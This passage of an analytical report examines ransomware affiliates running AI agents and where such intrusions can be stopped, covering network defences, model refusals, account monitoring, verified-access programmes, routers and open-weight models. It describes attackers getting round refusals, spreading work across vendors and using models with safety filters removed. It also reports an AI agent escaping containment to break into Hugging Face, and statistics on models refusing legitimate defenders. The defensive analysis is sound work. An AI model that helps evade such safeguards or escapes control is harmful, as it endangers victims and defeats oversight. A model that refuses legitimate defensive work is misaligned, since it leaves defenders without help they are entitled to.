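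The attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and the NCSC said the tools gave the agents nothing a typical attacker lacked. But the agents were faster and searched more thoroughly than people working by hand, learned from failures immediately, and cost little to run. They were also noisy, which made them easy to detect, although the NCSC warned that later systems might be quieter.

The agency singled out easy openings such as default or leaked passwords and badly configured systems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* reports that, in the NCSC's annual figures, 88% of incidents at large organizations likewise began through familiar routes: public-facing applications, phishing, misuse of real accounts and remote services. But those figures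 stop at the end of August, just before the rise the agency described.

The NCSC's statement is the best general evidence, because the agency hears from victims as well as from companies that find exposed servers. The agency does not give a public count of the attacks, so the size of the rise is unknown. Some of the rise could also reflect better detection, because agents leave distinctive traces and investigators who have learned to recognize them will find more cases.

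Whether the agents added "no new capability" also depends on which attackers they are compared with. An agent mainly saves time for an experienced affiliate who already knows how to take over a Windows network, but it may let a beginner carry out an attack that would otherwise fail, even if every technique is ten years old. The NCSC compared the agents' tools with what a typical attacker has, while Morin was talking about beginners, so they disagree less than it first appears.

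The NCSC had earlier forecast that most criminal groups would adapt commercial and open-source models instead of building their own, which is what the INC and Gentlemen affiliates did. It also forecast that only highly capable states would realize the full potential of AI in advanced operations in the near term. None of the criminal cases here clearly contradicts that, because the agents mostly used simple methods.

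The agency's tone has since become more urgent. In early December it published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which points to the progress of the most advanced models. The post is compatible with the November statement because it concerns what stronger models make possible, whereas the statement concerned what attackers had been doing that autumn, often with cheap open models.

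So far, agents seem to have substantially increased how many organizations an attacker can try and how quickly. There is much less evidence that they get attackers into well-defended networks. Their effect on the skill an attacker needs is probably somewhere in between, since the attackers Amazon described got surprisingly far with limited ability but stopped when easy methods no longer worked.

### How to measure what agents add

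The attackers in all of these cases used AI. To measure how much it helped, researchers would also need to know what the same attackers would have done without it, and data from an exposed server can't show that.

Suppose an affiliate working by hand attacks 15 organizations in a week and gets into six. With agents, the same affiliate attacks 60 in a week and gets into 12. The number of compromised organizations has doubled, although the success rate has fallen from 40% to 20%. A researcher reading the session records would see mostly failures and might underestimate how much the agents helped. A fair comparison would count organizations entered per week of the operator's time, or per dollar, along with how far the attacker got in each.

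An experiment could measure what an agent adds fairly directly. Researchers would build identical copies of a test network, recruit both experienced security testers and beginners, and randomly assign each person to work with or without an agent for the same number of hours. They could compare how many people gained administrator rights, how long it took and how many alarms they set off. They should also count serious mistakes, such as losing an encryption key or making a firewall unreachable.

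The comparison group, working without an agent, should have the scripts and scanners that criminals already use. Affiliates automated much of their work long before language models, so comparing agents with someone who types every command by hand would exaggerate the effect. Including beginners is just as important. If agents helped them far more than experts, the main danger would be a larger number of attackers, whereas if experts gained more, it would be existing affiliates carrying out more attacks.

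A test network has no employees who might notice something strange and disconnect a machine, so the experiment would need to be checked against real attacks. One way is to compare the same crew's intrusions before and after it starts using agents. Investigators could do this for the INC and Gentlemen affiliates if enough victims shared their logs, since the affiliates' payments to OpenRouter should show when the heavy use began. The comparison would have to account for other changes, such as a new flaw in a popular product that made everyone's attacks easier.

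Even if agents helped one crew attack many more organizations, the total number of victims would not necessarily rise by as much, because an unfixed remote-support server is open to every crew that finds it. If another affiliate would have broken in a month later anyway, the agents mostly changed who got the ransom and how soon. The attack added a victim if the owner would have installed the fix before then. The figure of 62 targeted organizations doesn't distinguish between these cases, and nobody has published how many organizations the same affiliates attacked before they had agents.

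## Where such intrusions can be stopped

Both the organizations that the affiliates attacked and the companies that supplied their AI models could have interrupted the attacks. An organization can fix the weaknesses that let attackers in, and disconnect attackers when it notices suspicious activity. An AI company can refuse harmful requests, monitor for misuse and close accounts.

Defenders have the same chances to intervene when an AI agent carries out the intrusion. Sophos (2026) quotes its chief technology officer, John Peterson, as saying that attackers still need a way in, move between computers and take data out through channels that defenders can observe. He says the difference is how fast they do it.

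### Keeping attackers out

Installing the vendor's patch is the most direct way to protect an edge system. *Hospitality Hacks and Retail Reality Checks* (2026), from Palo Alto Networks' Unit 42, lists this first in its advice on The Gentlemen. An organization that promptly patched its SimpleHelp server and reset its passwords had closed that route long before SOCRadar's report. But cPanel users may have faced attacks for two months before a patch existed.

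Taking a system off the internet also protects it against flaws that nobody has fixed yet. A company can't do this with a VPN gateway its employees need, but it can usually keep the page where administrators change the settings off the internet. AWS recommends this, or at least accepting connections only from known addresses. A company can switch off an old support server if it knows the server exists.

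Neither measure stops an attacker who logs in with a stolen password. After investigating Aur0ra, Sophos recommended phishing-resistant login, fixing internet-facing devices, monitoring EDR alerts and responding quickly, according to Help Net Security. With ordinary two-step login, an employee types in a code from a phone, which an attacker can collect through a convincing fake page and use. A phishing-resistant method, such as a hardware security key, checks the site's address, so it does not work on the fake page.

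This would stop most attempts to use a stolen password, but not the attacks on FortiClient EMS and cPanel, whose flaws let an attacker skip the login. It also wouldn't stop someone who has stolen a logged-in browser session.

### Limiting what an intruder can do

Once an attacker is inside, the next obstacle is a divided network, in which each computer can reach only the systems it needs. If an agent gets in through a salesperson's VPN account, it should be able to find the sales files but not the backup server. It then sees much less of the network and has fewer places to try a stolen password. This matters more against an agent than against a person, because an agent will keep trying login pages after a person would get bored.

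Separate passwords make it harder for attackers to become domain administrators. In at least one network that AWS investigated, the attackers obtained the domain administrator's password, which was either reused from the firewall or weak. Amazon advises companies to check whether their VPN and Windows accounts share passwords, and to change the passwords of accounts that run backups.

Defenders have to watch the network to notice the mapping and the theft of files. ThaiCERT's *Emerging Ransomware Group “The Gentlemen” Expands Globally Using SystemBC Botnet* (2026), from Thailand's national cybersecurity response team, advises organizations to monitor their domain controllers and look for unusual connections to proxy servers. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates took files out through tunnels, so such connections might have exposed them.

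Lists of known malicious programs and addresses are less useful against these intrusions. Amazon warns that the attackers it studied relied on tools that security testers also use, so finding one is weak evidence of an attack. It recommends looking for unusual behavior instead, such as a VPN user who suddenly connects to many internal machines.

An alert only helps if someone acts on it in time. Matt Hull of NCC Group told Computer Weekly that hidden tunnels and rapid deployment across a whole network leave defenders less time before encryption. In one of the ShinyHunters intrusions, the attackers needed about three hours to take over a victim's cloud systems. If an alert arrives at 6 p.m. and nobody reads it until 9 a.m., an attacker working at that speed could have finished by about 9 p.m. Someone therefore has to be able to disconnect a computer at night without waiting for a manager's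 permission. A small company may need to pay an outside firm for this.

The affiliates' mixed results against EDR suggest that the security software on some victims' computers kept working. If so, some of those victims may have had alerts to act on.

The last control is a backup that the attacker can't reach or change. Amazon recommends isolating backup servers from the rest of the network and keeping copies that even an administrator can't alter. A copy on a disconnected disk also works, if it is kept up to date. These backups help against encryption but not against the theft of files.

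Good defenses can also divert attackers to other organizations. The attackers in Amazon's case moved on to easier targets when they met resistance. The total number of victims would therefore fall by less than the number of attacks that individual defenders stop, at least until most of the easy targets have improved their defenses too.

### What one change would have done about the reused password

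In one intrusion, the same password gave access to the VPN, servers, remote-management system, backups and security management platform. The table assumes that the attackers had this password and that the organization had made only one change beforehand.

| Change | What the password would no longer open | What the attackers could still do |
|---|---|---|
| A different password for every system | Four of the five systems | Use the one system that the password belonged to |
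| Phishing-resistant login on the VPN | The VPN | Use the other four, if they got inside another way |
| Phishing-resistant login on all five | All five | Try stolen sessions or software flaws |
| A different password for backups | The backups | Control many computers and search them for the backup password |
| A different password for security management | The security platform | Use the other four, while defenders keep their alerts |
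| Remote management, backups and security on a separate network | Those three, from an ordinary VPN connection | Enter the VPN and servers, and steal data |
| An offline backup copy | Nothing | Do everything except destroy that copy |
| All software fixes installed | Nothing | Use all five |

The easiest useful change is to use a different password for every system, which a password manager makes fairly simple. This would have left the attacker with access to one system instead of five. How much that helps depends on which system it is. An attacker who can reach only the VPN has to find another way into everything else, but one who can reach the remote management system may still be able to run programs on hundreds of computers.

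Phishing-resistant login on all five systems would have been better still, but it requires five separate changes, and older systems may not support it. A company that can protect only some of them should probably start with the VPN and remote management. The VPN is the easiest login to try from outside, and remote management gives an intruder the most control from a single password.

The separate network would have protected better against encryption than against theft. The attackers could still have read the servers' files, but they would have had a harder time destroying the backups and turning off the alarms. An organization that fears publication of its patients' records more than a week without computers might therefore choose different defenses than a factory would.

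### What a model's refusal can do

AI companies can train a model to decline harmful requests. They can also run separate programs that screen requests and block some. Both methods work best when a request has almost no legitimate use.

Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* lists mass data theft and ransomware development among the uses that Anthropic blocks by default, even for approved security professionals.

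Many other requests are harder to judge. A company may hire penetration testers to break into its network and report the weaknesses. A tester and a ransomware affiliate may both ask for help with the same flaw in the same firewall, in the same words. The tester has the firewall owner's permission, but a model can't confirm this from the request. Anthropic calls such work "high risk dual use" and also blocks it by default, but lets defenders apply for an exception.

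Refusals did not reliably stop the INC and Gentlemen operators, according to The Hacker News.

A model that refused every obvious attack would still help with much of an intrusion. An agent inside a network lists computers, reads documents, logs in to servers and copies files, as the company's own administrator does every day. A request to write ransomware is much easier to recognize and refuse, but an affiliate has little reason to make one because the ransomware group supplies the ransomware.

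Refusals still slow an attacker down, and may put off a beginner who doesn't know what else to try. A series of refused requests can also draw the AI company's attention to an account.

### What refusals cost defenders

Models also refuse people trying to protect their own systems. *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) examined 2,390 interactions with AI from a US college competition in which students defend live systems against professional testers. The models refused in about 290 of them (12.2%), although every request came from a defender.

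The models refused 43.8% of prompts about system hardening (changing a system's settings to make it more secure), 34.3% of those about malware analysis, and none about reading logs. Prompts that contained words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", were 2.72 times as likely to be refused, even when the student had explained the defensive purpose. The models thus seem to have reacted partly to vocabulary, which is a poor guide to intent.

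Campbell's figures measure only the drawbacks of refusals. The data included no attackers, so the figures can't show how many attacks the same refusals would have prevented.

Restrictions on AI models can also hinder defenders, as a case from July 2026 shows. An AI agent built with OpenAI's technology escaped containment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent*, leading US models declined to analyze data from the attack, so Hugging Face used GLM-5.2, a Chinese model. OpenAI later brought the company into its program for trusted defenders, but too late for the first analysis. In *The safety penalty*, a post from Cisco's security researchers, Bianco (2026) also complains that restrictive models hinder responses to ongoing incidents.

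The independent consultant Lukasz Olejnik told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers still have capable models puts them at a disadvantage. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment firm Baird, agreed that the restrictions cause problems, but argued that companies should control who gets which capabilities rather than drop their safeguards. Kothari's argument seems stronger because it addresses Olejnik's complaint without giving every affiliate the same help, though it only works if AI companies can tell defenders from attackers.

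### Monitoring and bans

An AI company that monitors accounts can consider many requests together, which a model answering one of them can't do. Mapping one company's network is ordinary work for an administrator. But if an account asks an agent to map the networks of 20 unrelated companies in a month, it belongs to either a security testing firm or an attacker, and a testing firm can usually prove its identity.

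Anthropic found the 2025 espionage campaign through monitoring. OpenAI also looks for misuse and has banned accounts with suspicious activity, according to ITPro's *OpenAI turns to red teamers to prevent malicious ChatGPT use*. OpenAI's plans from December 2025 combined bans with refusals and systems that block harmful outputs, so an attacker who gets past one may still face another.

A ban comes after the attacker has done some work, and it doesn't return stolen files. The attacker may also open another account or switch to another company's models. Help Net Security reports that the Aur0ra operators used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first, then added others, including models from xAI and Moonshot. Sophos thinks the change may be related to the operators' move from building tools to breaking into networks. Because the operators used several companies' models, each company could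 have seen only part of their work.

OpenAI has recently strengthened its monitoring, particularly for its most capable models. On 5 November 2026, it released GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting software flaws, to a small group of vetted customers. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*, OpenAI checks whether the model's behavior matches what the user has permission to do, and by default accepts requests only from approved networks. The network restriction could also stop someone who has stolen a customer's login, unless they are already inside the customer's network.

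These measures came too late to affect the sessions on the affiliates' servers, and they protect a model that the affiliates are not known to have used. It is unclear whether OpenRouter, Anthropic or Moonshot closed the affiliates' accounts.

### Verified access for security professionals

A request often doesn't show who is asking, so AI companies have started to check the customer instead. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) describes a shift at OpenAI from restricting what models can do to verifying who can use the most sensitive abilities.

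Anthropic expanded its own program on 6 October 2026, two weeks before SOCRadar published its findings. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access:

| Level | Work it covers | Who can apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Responding to incidents, analyzing malware, checking flaws | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorized penetration tests, developing exploits | Organizations, with up to 75 users | Two weeks, but currently longer |
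| Specialized | Authorized tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organizations, with up to 25 users | None |

Individuals need a government-issued photo ID. A testing firm that wants Red Team access can qualify with a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering a software flaw. In-house teams have to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Faking an accredited company with a public record takes an affiliate much more work than lying in a prompt.

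Anthropic still prohibits extortion and mass destruction of data at every level. It also requires most approved customers to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. This matters because verifying a customer's identity doesn't rule out later misuse. A dishonest employee at a genuine testing firm, for example, would pass the check.

A verified account is also worth stealing, since it comes with weaker safeguards. SOCRadar claims that more than 80,000 organizations have had AI logins stolen. That figure comes from an advertisement for one of its tools, but the problem is plausible because stealer malware can copy an AI login like any other. Red Team access already requires phishing-resistant login, and Defense access will require it from 15 December 2026. Much the same protection would have helped the ransomware victims.

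OpenAI's Daybreak program has two levels. Daybreak Blue is for work such as malware analysis and incident response, while Daybreak Red adds models trained for more advanced security research, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Launches Two-Tier Security Access Program Alongside GPT 5.6 Cyber*. OpenAI has acknowledged in *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* that its usual screening can block legitimate defensive work.

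The difference between the two levels can be large. According to OpenAI's figures in TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*, the general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of a set of security requests with its normal safeguards and 2.0% with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95%. Blue access removes the separate screening, so most of the remaining refusals probably came from the model's own training. The requests may also have been unusually sensitive. If so, a defender doing everyday work would notice much less difference between the levels.

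### Who pays for verification

Verification is easiest for large, established firms. A person who tests networks alone can get only Anthropic's Defense access, which does not cover penetration testing. A small firm without one of the recognized credentials must have been registered for at least a year and employ two certified testers, among other requirements. A good tester whose firm is less than a year old may therefore get less help than a large competitor.

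Approval for a firm's own systems also doesn't cover its clients' systems. Penetration testers do most of their work for clients, so they need to apply again, and Anthropic aims to decide on that second application in about a week. According to an earlier version of the program's page, from October, Anthropic also considers the legal environment an organization operates in and whether someone could force it to hand over its access. Honest testers in some countries may be unable to meet these conditions.

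Anthropic acknowledges that even approved users can still have requests refused by mistake, and some researchers complain that Daybreak Blue's limits leave them worse off than attackers, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026).

The wait is a bigger problem during an attack. Two days is quick for an application, but the intrusion described above took three hours. An organization that expects to use AI during an incident should apply before it has one, but a hospital with two IT staff may not think of this. AI companies could shorten the wait by letting verified incident-response firms vouch for a victim within minutes, although criminals would then have a reason to impersonate those firms.

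Verification seems a better way to separate testers from affiliates than guessing from a prompt. It shifts some of the burden from all defenders to those who can't easily prove who they are, so it would help if the AI companies published how many applicants they reject and how many of those turn out to be legitimate.

### What a model router can see

The affiliates reached their models through OpenRouter, which put another company between them and the makers of the models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) notes that when a customer uses a third-party platform, OpenAI has less direct knowledge of who the user is, what system they are working on and why. OpenAI may therefore limit its more permissive models on such platforms. Other model makers have the same problem.

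A router's operator can see which account paid, when the requests came in and which models they went to. It also handles the text of each request on its way to the model, although its privacy rules may prevent it from keeping or reading that text. In this case the affiliates used Claude and Kimi. Anthropic could have seen only the requests to Claude, and Moonshot at most those to Kimi, but the router's operator could have linked the two sets of requests.

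This makes a router a good place to stop an attacker. If Anthropic blocks a customer, they may still have access to every other model on the router, but if the router closes their account, they lose all the models at once and have to set up payment and software again elsewhere.

The $23,900 that the affiliates spent would not have identified them by itself, because many software companies spend more than that on legitimate work. The router would need to combine the payments with other evidence, such as reports from the model companies or signs of activity in many unrelated networks. Reading customers' requests to find such signs would intrude on their privacy, because they may send medical questions or unpublished code.

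A model company can verify users who reach its models through another company if the two cooperate. Under Anthropic's program, users of participating platforms can link their accounts and apply for Defense or Red Team access. But Anthropic offers the program on Amazon's Bedrock service only to certain organizations, because Bedrock doesn't yet support the human review of automated safety warnings that Anthropic normally requires. If a router sent a stable, private customer number with each request, model companies could recognize repeated misuse without learning the customer's name.

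### Why nobody can withdraw an open-weight model

All of these controls depend on a company being able to refuse a user. The developer of an open-weight model publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds. Anyone can download a copy, and the developer can't take it back. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that users can permanently remove a model's refusals, and that developers don't know how people use the models. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, compared with about 600 in 2024.

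The Gentlemen's leaked chats mention such a model. DCOD's *Ransomware The Gentlemen bouscule le marché avec un split à 90%* (2026) reports that members used a modified version of the Chinese open-weight model Qwen, which they described as free of safety filters. It helped them write control panels, sort through stolen documents and map victims' networks.

Another affiliate of The Gentlemen ran an agent on a model from DeepSeek, which also publishes its models' weights. In July 2026, the news site Cybernews found the affiliate's server, which held 3.1 terabytes of data from more than 30 companies, according to ETN's *AI-agentti murtautuu yritykseen neljällä dollarilla*. The model cost between $0.40 and $4 per targeted company. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates spent about $385 for each of their estimated 62 targeted organizations, if all the money went on those attacks. The agents may have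 done very different amounts of work, but if an affiliate can manage with a cheaper model, the price of commercial models is clearly not much of a barrier.

Attackers who use open-weight models can sometimes still be stopped. The strongest of these models need expensive hardware, so many people pay a hosting company to run them. That company can close a customer's account even though it can't withdraw the model. The DeepSeek bill suggests that this affiliate paid for such a service, in which case the provider could have cut off access. An attacker can avoid this only by running the model on their own machines, which they have to buy and maintain.

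Controls on commercial models are still useful. The INC and Gentlemen affiliates spent nearly $24,000 through a commercial router when they could have downloaded an open-weight model for free, so they presumably thought the paid service was better or more convenient. Losing the account would have taken away some of that advantage, though the advantage will shrink as open-weight models improve.
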